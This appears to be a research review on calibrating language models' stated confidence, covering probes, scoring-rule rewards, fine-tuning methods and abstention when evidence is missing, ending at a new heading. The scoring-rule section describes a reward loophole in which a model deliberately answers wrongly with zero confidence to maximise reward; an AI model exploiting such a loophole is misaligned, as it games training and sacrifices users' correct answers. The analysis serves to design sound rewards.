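A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. Researchers can fit a weighted sum of these numbers, called a linear probe, to predict a property of the answer. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used probes to look for directions that predict accuracy and stated confidence in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

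Miao and Ungar measured accuracy by asking a model only to answer questions and counting how often it was right over 50 samples. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the output of a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. They fitted another probe to stated confidence and compared the two probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They conclude that the model has information about how likely it is to be right but doesn't use it when it states a confidence.

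Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so a cosine near zero shows only that the probes found no shared direction. Miao and Ungar also found ten directions each for accuracy and confidence. The average angles between the two sets were 76° to 80°, compared with about 79° for random sets. But the result depends on the method used to find the directions. When they subtracted the average activations for low values from those for high values, the cosine between accuracy and confidence reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem.

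Miao and Ungar think this reversal happens because reasoning interferes with the confidence signal. Their method casts doubt on that explanation, because they asked the model for its confidence before the solution and used activations from the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning.

They have stronger evidence that the confidence direction affects what the model writes. Adding a multiple of this direction to Mistral-7B's activations raised its average stated confidence on maths problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting the same multiple lowered it to 23%. They then chose an adjustment for each question so that the stated confidence would match the accuracy probe's prediction. This cut ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of this improvement comes from the probe, which they had fitted to questions with known answers, because the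 adjustment makes the model write a number close to the probe's prediction.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) challenges the idea that stated confidence ignores the answer. It reports that the model forms a confidence signal while writing its answer, before it is asked for a rating, then stores the signal and retrieves it later. The signal explains differences in stated confidence that token probabilities do not, which the paper takes as a sign that the signal reflects how well the answer fits the question. These findings and the idea they challenge could be reconciled if the answer influences the rating only slightly.

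Other work has located components that control how much confidence a model expresses. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated stated confidence to a small circuit and improves calibration by intervening on it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* describes 20 internal features linked to uncertainty in Qwen3-4B. Strengthening them by a factor of 2.5 or more corrected about 94% of the cases in which the model had wrongly expressed certainty. Uncertainty was the right response in all of those cases, so the figure doesn't show that the model would stay certain when it should.

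### Why an honest probability earns the most

If training rewards the wrong thing, developers can change the reward. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so an honest probability gets the best average score. Suppose the reward is minus the squared error, an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, and the model states a confidence $q$. The average reward is then

$$R(q) = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

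which is highest at $q = p$. If $p$ is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns −0.21 on average and stating 0.95 earns −0.27.

Some penalties for error reward overconfidence. Suppose the reward were minus the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, scored 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 would earn −0.42 on average, while stating 1 would earn −0.30. The model would do best by claiming certainty about every answer that was more likely right than wrong.

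The Brier reward has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. A model can give an answer that it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive the maximum reward of zero. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding a point for being right:

$$\text{reward} = y - (q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model has no reason to sacrifice accuracy for calibration.

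Not every proper scoring rule could replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic score gives $\log q$ for a right answer and $\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. If a right answer also gets one point, a model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$. With natural logarithms, this is −0.19 when $p$ is 0.5, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets zero. The model therefore gets a higher reward for deliberate errors whenever its best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

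### Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward

Damani and colleagues have the model reason about a question, give an answer, assess its uncertainty and then state a confidence. A program checks the answer and computes the reward. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. Nobody has to tell the model the correct probability, because if it states 90% on a type of question that it gets right 60% of the time, replies with lower confidence will earn more reward on average.

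They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on the same HotpotQA questions, which varied in how much of the supporting text the model saw. The table compares the result with right-or-wrong training, and with a separate classifier trained to predict whether the answers from right-or-wrong training were correct. The last three columns are averages over six question sets not used in training.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
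|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness plus Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. But the trained model's confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant. Giving every answer 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235, compared with the model's 0.21. On the other question sets, the model's ECE was 0.21, about half that of the base model but still large. On those sets it also tended to give too much total confidence to incompatible answers, the inconsistency that Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe.

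The Brier reward improved calibration more than prompting the model to assess its uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward to make that assessment, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the Brier reward to skip the assessment, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the other model's.

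*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train only the confidence a model gives after it has answered. The reward depends on that confidence and on whether the answer was right, and is a version of the logarithmic score with its extreme values limited. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration alone can encourage deliberate errors, but that danger should be smaller here because the answer is fixed before the model generates its confidence.

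*ConfTuner* (2025) uses a proper scoring rule without reinforcement learning. It applies a form of the Brier score to the probabilities the model gives to all the confidence levels it might write, so ordinary fine-tuning can adjust those probabilities directly. The paper proves that this "tokenized" Brier score is also a proper scoring rule.

Seo and colleagues compared ConfTuner with their own method, ADVICE, which uses questions the model can answer correctly. They pair each right answer with a wrong one the model also produced, and train the model to state higher confidence in the right one. On TriviaQA, which they used to train ADVICE, three models had an ECE of 0.17 to 0.33 before training and 0.05 to 0.15 after training with either method. The results below are for MMLU, which they did not use to train ADVICE.

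| Model | ECE before | ECE, ConfTuner | ECE, ADVICE | AUROC before | AUROC, ConfTuner | AUROC, ADVICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.269 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.353 | 0.360 | 0.287 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.210 | 0.110 | 0.056 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Both methods made confidence more informative for all three models, unlike Leng and colleagues' reward corrections. For Mistral-7B, ConfTuner left ECE slightly worse but raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.71, so a simple rescaling such as Platt scaling could probably turn its scores into well-calibrated probabilities. The comparison doesn't settle whether models are overconfident mainly because they ignore their own answers, because ConfTuner had a higher AUROC than ADVICE for two of the three models without an explicit term tying confidence to the answer.

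### A training set with no low confidence

Confidence training can also fail completely. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered an attempt to train Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to state its confidence more accurately. Before training, 97.7% of the model's confidence ratings on trivia questions were at or near the maximum, and the ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554, where 0.5 is chance). A linear probe on the model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.805, so the activations contained information about correctness that the training could have drawn on.

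Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and set a target confidence for each question, from 5% if no answer was right to 95% if all ten were. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, Cacioli planned to keep only questions where the model's most common answer was right. The model got 48% of the questions right every time and 36% wrong every time, so this filter removed nearly all the low targets. Most of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target of 95%, and a model can fit such data well by always stating 95%.

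After training, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered plan, this result meant stopping the project. Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, an exploratory step outside the plan, and AUROC rose to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the targets between questions as a control, AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets, not from practice with the format.

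The rescued model almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 77% of the time at 95% confidence and 22% of the time at 5%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was still only 49.7%. Since accuracy had fallen just as far with the filter in place, the wrong answers in the training data probably did not cause the drop.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

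Even when training works, it is not obvious what the model has learned. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They defined accuracy as the probability that a model gives to the correct option. They compared it with output consistency, a measure of how far the probability is concentrated on one option, whether or not that option is right:

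$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities and $M$ is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is right, its accuracy is 0.97, and if that option is wrong, its accuracy is 0.01.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics that Yax and colleagues had held out. The two figures come from different kinds of score. Instead of asking the trained models for a number, Yax and colleagues read the confidence from a probe, which they trained together with small adjustments to the model.

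The trained score tracked accuracy more closely than consistency in arithmetic, but the reverse was true in medicine. In arithmetic, where the held-out problems closely resembled the training problems, the score for Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the held-out topics were less similar to the training topics, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94. The medical score was still informative about accuracy, because a model that gets most questions right is usually right when its answers are consistent. But it greatly overestimated accuracy on many questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

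Yax and colleagues then tested each trained model on the other datasets. The confidence scores of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medical questions. The further a question was from the training data, the more the scores tracked consistency instead of accuracy. The models learned to track consistency early in training and learned to track accuracy later, only on questions similar to the training questions.

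Yax and colleagues' explanation is that a model can learn how well it does on familiar kinds of question, much as an outside observer could. On unfamiliar kinds, it can rely only on how strongly it favours one answer. A model may have learned a false claim as firmly as a true one, and they suggest that such errors may be impossible to detect from its internal state. They tested only fairly small models, which answered without reasoning first, so larger models that reason first might do better.

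Repeated sampling can also miss errors that a model makes consistently. Meyer and colleagues took trivia answers from two models and compared each answer with three more samples from the same model. All three samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

Missing context can also produce confident, consistent errors. If a patient's notes lack the scan, a model may give the same wrong diagnosis every time, and a confidence score that tracks how consistent its answers are will stay high. The score would probably fall only if the training data included similar cases where missing information made the model's usual answer wrong.

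## Confidence in an answer and confidence that nothing is missing

A confidence score usually rates the answer a model has given. A doctor deciding whether to order a scan also needs an estimate of whether the notes are good enough to answer from, and may want to know how much of the usual work-up is still to come. These quantities can differ widely for the same patient.

### Three kinds of estimate

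Answer confidence is the probability that a particular answer is correct. Sufficiency confidence is the probability, judged before answering, that the available context is enough to answer correctly. A completeness estimate is a judgement of what share of the relevant information is available.

Suppose a patient's notes include no scan. Among patients with notes like these, 70% have appendicitis, 20% have ovarian torsion and 10% have something else. Over many samples, the model answers "appendicitis" 80% of the time and "ovarian torsion" 20% of the time. A calibrated answer confidence is then 0.7 for appendicitis and 0.2 for torsion. Before the model has answered, the chance that its answer will be right is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. In general,

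$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,P(a \text{ is correct} \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the context and $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the chance that the model gives answer $a$. If doctors normally collect four kinds of evidence in such cases and the notes contain three, the completeness estimate is 75%. All three figures are accurate, and a prompt that simply asks for "confidence" leaves it unclear which one the model should give.

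Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, measured how a model's success changes with the evidence it sees. In their terms, an evidence state is a question together with the subset of its evidence shown to the model. A state's success rate is the share of correct answers when the model answers repeatedly from that state. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-9B in two cases, with ten answers per state. One case concerns a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder that a biopsy confirms. The other is a roundabout question about when the Republicans took control of the US Senate, which requires one paragraph to identify the party, one to identify the chamber and one for the date.

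| Case | Evidence shown | Share of the evidence | Right answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | History | 1 of 4 sections | 2 |
| Newborn | History, physical examination | 2 of 4 | 4 |
| Newborn | History, X-ray | 2 of 4 | 4 |
| Newborn | History, X-ray, biopsy | 3 of 4 | 10 |
| Newborn | Everything | 4 of 4 | 10 |
| Senate | Question alone | 0 of 3 paragraphs | 1 |
| Senate | Party, chamber | 2 of 3 | 0 |
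| Senate | Everything | 3 of 3 | 2 |

The X-ray shows a blockage low in the bowel but doesn't distinguish Hirschsprung disease from other causes. Four of the ten answers based on it were still right, so each was partly a lucky guess. Anyone who graded only one of those four would conclude that the model had enough information to answer.

A model can also fill a gap with knowledge from its training. The biopsy report mentions missing nerve cells without explaining what their absence means, and the model supplies the link to Hirschsprung disease. In the Senate case, the one right answer to the bare question must have come from memory or a guess, because the model was given no evidence.

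A context can also look complete while missing a fact needed for the answer. Li and colleagues replaced the paragraph containing the date with an unhelpful one on a related subject, so the model still saw three paragraphs. Two of them answered parts of the question, but none of the model's ten answers was right.

In both cases, the completeness of the evidence was a poor predictor of whether the model would answer correctly. The model was always right with 75% of the evidence on the newborn, but only 20% of the time with all of the evidence on the Senate.

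Researchers use "sufficient" in two ways. Many test sets label a context sufficient if it contains the facts the answer needs, and the label is the same for every model. Li and colleagues instead measure sufficiency by the success rate, so a context that lacks a needed fact can still be sufficient for a model that already knows the fact. Sufficiency confidence as defined above follows their usage, but most research on models' activations uses the fixed labels.

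### Why an absent fact might leave confidence too high

A model's confidence score depends only on the context shown, so a missing fact can lower the score only if the model has learned to expect that something may be missing. Training examples usually contain what their answers need, so models learn to expect too few gaps, which would lead them to overstate their confidence when information is missing. Calibration on ordinary questions doesn't correct this, because a model can be calibrated on average and still fail to lower its confidence when evidence is missing.

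The claim that scores depend only on the context is almost trivially true, since a model can't react to a scan result it hasn't seen. But it can respond to signs that the result is missing, such as a note that it is pending, because those signs are in the context.

A short formula shows how much the model's expectations matter. Let $m$ be the chance that a context of a certain kind lacks something decisive, $s_1$ the success rate when nothing decisive is missing, and $s_0$ the success rate when something is. The overall success rate is

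$$s = (1-m)\,s_1 + m\,s_0$$

If the model's confidence reflects a different chance $\hat m$ but is otherwise accurate, its overconfidence is

$$(m - \hat m)(s_1 - s_0)$$

Suppose $s_1$ is 0.9 and $s_0$ is 0.1. If a model's confidence is calibrated for gaps in 10% of cases, that confidence is 0.82. If gaps actually occur in half of cases, the success rate is 0.5 and the model is overconfident by 0.32. The same formula gives underconfidence when gaps are less frequent than the rate the model has learned, so showing that models are overconfident requires evidence about that learned rate.

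### Whether models learn to expect complete information

The claim about training examples is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. Instruction tuning is a more likely source of the problem than pretraining, because its examples pair a request with a good reply, and the people who write them may seldom include requests that nobody could answer. In pretraining, a model always has to predict the next token without seeing the rest of the document, so it is constantly trained on incomplete information. For example, if a case report gives the scan result only in its last paragraph, calibrated predictions before that point have to allow for several results.

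In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) write that few datasets exist for training models on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, and even fewer include unanswerable ones. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on questions that came with a passage, which sometimes lacked the answer. They scored how well each model spotted the unanswerable questions by F1, which combines the share of flagged questions that were unanswerable with the share of unanswerable questions that the model flagged. A perfect score is 100.

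When the prompt did not mention that a question might be unanswerable, Flan-T5 scored 37.3 on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD, and 8.2 on MuSiQue, whose questions require information from several paragraphs. Adding an instruction on what to reply if the passage lacked the answer raised the scores to 91.5 and 74.7. On answerable questions, the instruction reduced the models' exact matches with the reference answer by 7.1% on average. The models may assign too low a probability to missing information until the prompt mentions it. The results fit equally well with the models simply following instructions, since the original prompt asked for an answer and offered no alternative.

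Examples in the prompt provide a small test of the same idea. Slobodkin and colleagues added two worked examples with answerable questions to the prompt without the hint. OPT-IML's score on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 43.9 to 10.0, as the hypothesis predicts, but Flan-UL2's rose from 46.3 to 67.7. So complete examples don't always make a model worse at noticing gaps.

Fine-tuning experiments support the hypothesis more clearly. In Cacioli's experiment, removing nearly all the low-confidence targets from the training data produced a model whose confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that a sufficiency estimator trained only on complete evidence did worse than one trained on many evidence states. They also found that an estimator's average confidence stayed close to the success rate in its training data. An estimator trained on hospital cases that the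 model usually got right was too confident on harder exam-style cases, and one trained on the exam-style cases was too cautious on the hospital cases. Models can evidently learn to expect a certain success rate and apply it where it doesn't hold. But these experiments don't show how often gaps occur in ordinary instruction-tuning data.

Models do not always overstate how sufficient their evidence is. Li and colleagues had each model, before any special training, choose between answering and seeking more information, and used its probability of answering as its confidence. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three datasets, but Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three. These results average over complete and incomplete evidence, so a model that was underconfident overall could still have been overconfident when the decisive piece of evidence was missing.

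### Calibrated on average, wrong when evidence is missing

Suppose 90% of questions come with complete information and the model answers 90% of those correctly. The other 10% are incomplete, and the model answers 10% of those correctly. Its overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it reports 0.82 confidence on every question, it is calibrated overall, like the constant 0.6 in the first section's example, but its confidence is 0.08 too low on the complete questions and 0.72 too high on the incomplete ones.

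This error raises the cost of using the model. Suppose, as before, that a doctor's review costs 1 and acting on a wrong answer costs 5, so the system acts on an answer when the model's confidence is at least 0.8. If the model's confidence is always 0.82, the system acts on every answer. In 100 questions, 18 answers are wrong, for a total cost of 90. If the model's confidence is instead 0.9 on complete questions and 0.1 on incomplete ones, the system sends the ten incomplete questions to the doctor and acts on nine wrong answers, for a total cost of 55.

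A proper scoring rule does penalise the constant. Its Brier score is 0.1476, compared with 0.09 for the model that distinguishes the two kinds of question. The difference of 0.0576 is the incentive to learn the distinction, and it would fall to about 0.006 if only 1% of the questions were incomplete. Even a model trained with a proper scoring rule therefore gains little from learning to spot gaps if its training data rarely contain any.

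Li and colleagues define a stricter standard, evidence-state calibration, with two requirements. One is ordinary calibration over all the evidence states together. The other is evidence sensitivity, which concerns states of the same question. When the evidence changes from state $s$ to state $t$, confidence should change by as much as the success probability does:

$$c_t - c_s \approx p_t - p_s$$

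To show that calibration doesn't guarantee sensitivity, they split the squared error of a confidence score in two. Take one question with $n$ evidence states. Let $e_s = c_s - p_s$ be the error in state $s$ and $\bar e$ the average error over the question's states. Writing each error as the average plus a deviation gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_s e_s^2 = \bar e^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_s (e_s - \bar e)^2$$

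because the deviations add up to zero and the cross term disappears. The last term is the variance of the errors. The variance of any set of numbers is half the average squared difference between pairs of them, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_s (e_s - \bar e)^2 = \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{s,t}(e_t - e_s)^2$$

The difference between two errors is exactly the gap between the change in confidence and the change in success:

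$$e_t - e_s = (c_t - c_s) - (p_t - p_s) = \delta_{st}$$

Substituting this and writing $\bar c$ and $\bar p$ for the question's average confidence and success gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_s (c_s - p_s)^2 = (\bar c - \bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{s,t}\delta_{st}^2$$

Averaging over questions, weighted by their number of states, gives the full result. The term $(\bar c - \bar p)^2$ is the between-problem error, which is zero if the model's average confidence on each question is right. The term with $\delta_{st}$ is the within-problem error, which is zero only if confidence follows the evidence.

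A model can do well on the usual measures by knowing only which questions are hard:

| Question | Evidence | Success probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Complete | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Easy | Incomplete | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Hard | Complete | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hard | Incomplete | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, because the average success at each confidence level matches the confidence. They also rank answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.70. The between-problem error is zero. But confidence doesn't respond to the evidence, and the within-problem error is 0.04, the variance of success within each question. No score that stays the same across a question's states can reduce this error. Measuring it requires a test that shows each question in more than one state.

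Training can reduce both parts. Li and colleagues prove that the total squared error is at most half the amount by which the average logarithmic loss exceeds its minimum. This bound applies only to the evidence states in the training data, so training on complete questions doesn't guarantee it for incomplete ones.

### What an ideal reasoner would do

Missing information doesn't by itself cause overconfidence. If 70% of patients with a given set of notes have appendicitis, a reasoner who knows that figure will be 70% confident in the diagnosis and right 70% of the time. A scan would allow a more informative answer, but the reasoner is calibrated without it. Overconfidence needs a further cause, such as a wrong expectation about how often information is missing, or a failure to use signs in the context that something is missing.

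If nothing in the context distinguishes complete questions from incomplete ones, even an ideal reasoner would give a confidence of 0.82 to all of them. A researcher who later picks out the incomplete questions will find that confidence too high by 0.72, but only by using information the reasoner didn't have. Removing evidence in an experiment also changes how common gaps are. If every question appears once with complete evidence and once without, the average success rate is 0.5, and a reasoner used to gaps in 10% of questions will at first be overconfident by 0.32.

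So when a model is overconfident after evidence is removed, its reasoning is faulty only if it could have noticed that something was missing. In the newborn's case, a reader with medical training would know that the diagnosis needs a biopsy and could see that the notes didn't contain one.

Even an ideal reasoner could not always meet the requirement of evidence sensitivity. Suppose 100 patients have identical notes and 70 of them have appendicitis. The model answers "appendicitis" for every patient when it sees only the notes, and always answers correctly once it also sees the scan. Without the scan, the success probability is 1 for each of the 70 and 0 for each of the other 30. Adding the scan should therefore raise confidence by 0 for the 70 and by 1 for the 30, but nobody could tell the two groups apart from the notes. The best available response is to go from 0.7 to 1 for all of them,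 which leaves a within-problem error of 0.0525. A measured failure to follow the evidence can therefore include some error that no reader of the same notes could avoid.

People often allow too little for missing information. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment its authors published in 1978, in which students saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how often each was to blame. Some students saw a diagram with half of the main causes removed. The share they gave to "all other problems" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing causes. People may trust whoever drew the diagram to have listed the main causes, and Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this credibility explanation along with two others, availability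 and ambiguity. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. People who read about half of the information rated it as adequate as other people rated the full version, and they were more confident in their recommendation (71% against 65%). When some of them then read the rest, their confidence fell to 67%. But each half-length article argued for only one side, so the higher confidence may have come from seeing no conflicting arguments rather than from having less information. The choice also had no known right answer, so the experiment couldn't measure calibration.

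### Signs of insufficiency in a model's activations

A model's activations may contain information about a visible gap in the context even when its reply is confident. The fault would then lie in how the model expresses that information. Slobodkin and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on 800 questions per dataset to predict from a model's last layer whether a question was answerable. With the prompt that gave no hint, the probe on Flan-T5 had an F1 of 89.9 on SQuAD 2.0 and 77.5 on MuSiQue, compared with 37.3 and 8.2 for the model's own replies. Calling every question unanswerable would have scored about 67 and 57, so the last layer contained information that the replies did not show.

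In *Knowing When to Stop*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared probes with asking the model directly. They gave models portions of a document, each longer than the last by 10% of the full text, and labelled a portion sufficient if it included all the text needed for the answer. Their probes used attention heads, the separate units of attention within each layer.

| Model | F1 when asked directly | F1 of the probes |
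|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 52.6 | 88.3 |
| Mistral-8B | 69.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3 | 87.2 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.1 | 91.1 |

About half of the portions were sufficient, so always answering "sufficient" would score about 67. Longer portions were more likely to be sufficient, so a rule based only on the fraction of the document read could reach about 76. The probes did better than that in every model. The gap between probing and asking shrinks from about 36 points in the smallest model to 8 in the largest, which suggests that larger models express much more of this information when asked. But Xie and colleagues tested only whether the needed text had appeared, so a probe could do well on their task and still miss cases where a model has all the text and gets the answer wrong.

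Information in a model's activations may also have no effect on what the model writes. To test whether it does, Slobodkin and colleagues erased the information about answerability that a linear probe could use from Flan-UL2's activations. The F1 of the model's replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so it had been using at least some of that information.

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) found a single direction in the activations that controls abstention. They subtracted the average activations for answerable questions from those for unanswerable ones, at many positions in the model, and kept the difference that most increased the chance of the reply "unanswerable". When they added enough of this direction, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it lowered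 the rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. This is strong evidence that the direction affects whether a model abstains, but weaker evidence that it represents a judgement about missing information, because Lavi and colleagues selected it for its effect on abstention.

The direction carried over to datasets it did not come from, where it caught 7.4% fewer of the unanswerable questions on average, compared with a drop of 30.2% for an ordinary trained classifier. However, the best cut-off between answerable and unanswerable questions differed between datasets. When Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of the direction's apparent errors by hand, they found that the dataset's label was wrong in 26.

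Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested how far such probes generalise in six newer models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. A probe trained on one set of maths problems with missing quantities had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 on another such set. Probes transferred between two sets of passages with missing facts had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90. Results for transfer between maths and passages ranged from good to worse than chance, depending on the model and layer.

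It is unclear whether models represent a missing fact in the same way as a question that nobody can answer. The direction that Lavi and colleagues derived from passage questions worked moderately well on SelfAware, which includes questions that nobody can answer, once they reset the cut-off. But Kamiński and colleagues showed that a classifier that uses only which words appear in a question can separate SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.94, so success on that set may reflect wording rather than any representation of what is unknown.

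The probes did much worse in conversations where the user revealed the needed information one turn at a time. Probes trained on single questions classified the information as sufficient one to two turns too early in 74% to 98% of conversations. Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached an AUROC of about 0.93, but a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages reached 0.91. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only conversations at the same turn, the probes and the classifier did about equally well, so the activations added little information beyond the text in this setting.

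Kamiński and colleagues also used the probes to decide when four of the models should abstain. On single questions, the probes raised the share of correct behaviour by 15 to 21 percentage points over ordinary prompting, but a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary did 5 to 9 points better than the probes. Poor calibration was part of the problem. For two models examined more closely, the probe's fixed threshold flagged almost every maths problem and no questions from SQuAD 2.0. The probe still ranked questions better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

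In conversations, the probe decided when the model should ask a clarifying question. When Kamiński and colleagues replaced the probe with the true labels, the success rate rose by at most 8 points. Qwen3.5-9B did worse with the true labels, completing 72% of the tasks, compared with 76% with no such help. We would expect better detection to help much more if models only failed to express what they had computed. Kamiński and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to how the models used the user's clarifications.

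## What happens to confidence when evidence is withheld

Researchers can test whether a model's confidence changes with the evidence by asking it the same question with more and with less information. Some experiments remove a whole document or part of one, while others remove a single decisive fact or only the right option in a multiple-choice list. Some count how often the model answers, and others measure agreement among samples, token confidence or the confidence the model states.

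### Answering from insufficient documents

Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies what models do when those documents don't contain enough information to answer the question. It calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. For example, if the question is which country Ali lives in, a text stating only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. A context that supports a false answer still counts as sufficient, so labeling a context doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

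Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled the large datasets automatically. When given instructions and one worked example, its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 81% for checking whether the context contained the reference answer.

The tested models are from 2024, so the results are dated. The table shows what the models did on the 52 cases that people had labelled insufficient.

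| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 73% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10% | 56% | 35% |

Every model abstained on at least half of the 52 questions, but all except GPT-4o were wrong on most of the questions they answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 26 and got 21 wrong, while GPT-4o answered 20 and got 8 wrong.

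Right answers were much more common on three larger datasets, which the automatic rater labelled. GPT-4o was right 44% to 61% of the time when the context was insufficient, depending on the dataset, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 33% to 40% of the time. Joren and colleagues think the models already knew most of these answers. Others came from lucky guesses on yes/no questions, from documents that filled one gap in the model's knowledge, and from labelling mistakes. An "insufficient" label is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular model will fail.

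Adding documents also made models abstain less. On FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without documents and on 19% with them. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any context may raise a model's confidence. But 77% of the FreshQA contexts contained enough information to answer the question, so most of this drop is appropriate.

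The researchers' test of when a model should abstain gives more direct evidence about confidence. They had each model rate its confidence in its own answers, then trained a simple classifier to predict errors from that rating and a label for whether the context was sufficient. With Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, adding the label raised accuracy on the answered questions by more than 10% when the system answered only those with the lowest predicted risk of error. This gain implies that the model's confidence did not fully account for whether the context was sufficient. The label did not improve accuracy for the same model on MuSiQue.

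One of Joren and colleagues' training experiments bears on the hypothesis that models learn to expect complete information. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions and always used the reference answer as the target, even when the context was insufficient. Abstention fell from 11.8% to zero, and wrong answers rose from 59% to 69%. When they changed 400 of the targets to "I don't know", all for questions with insufficient context, abstention rose to only 2.2%. The hypothesis predicts these results, but the training was unstable, and they kept the version of each model with the most right answers, which favours versions that rarely abstain.

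### Passages that are silent, vague or false

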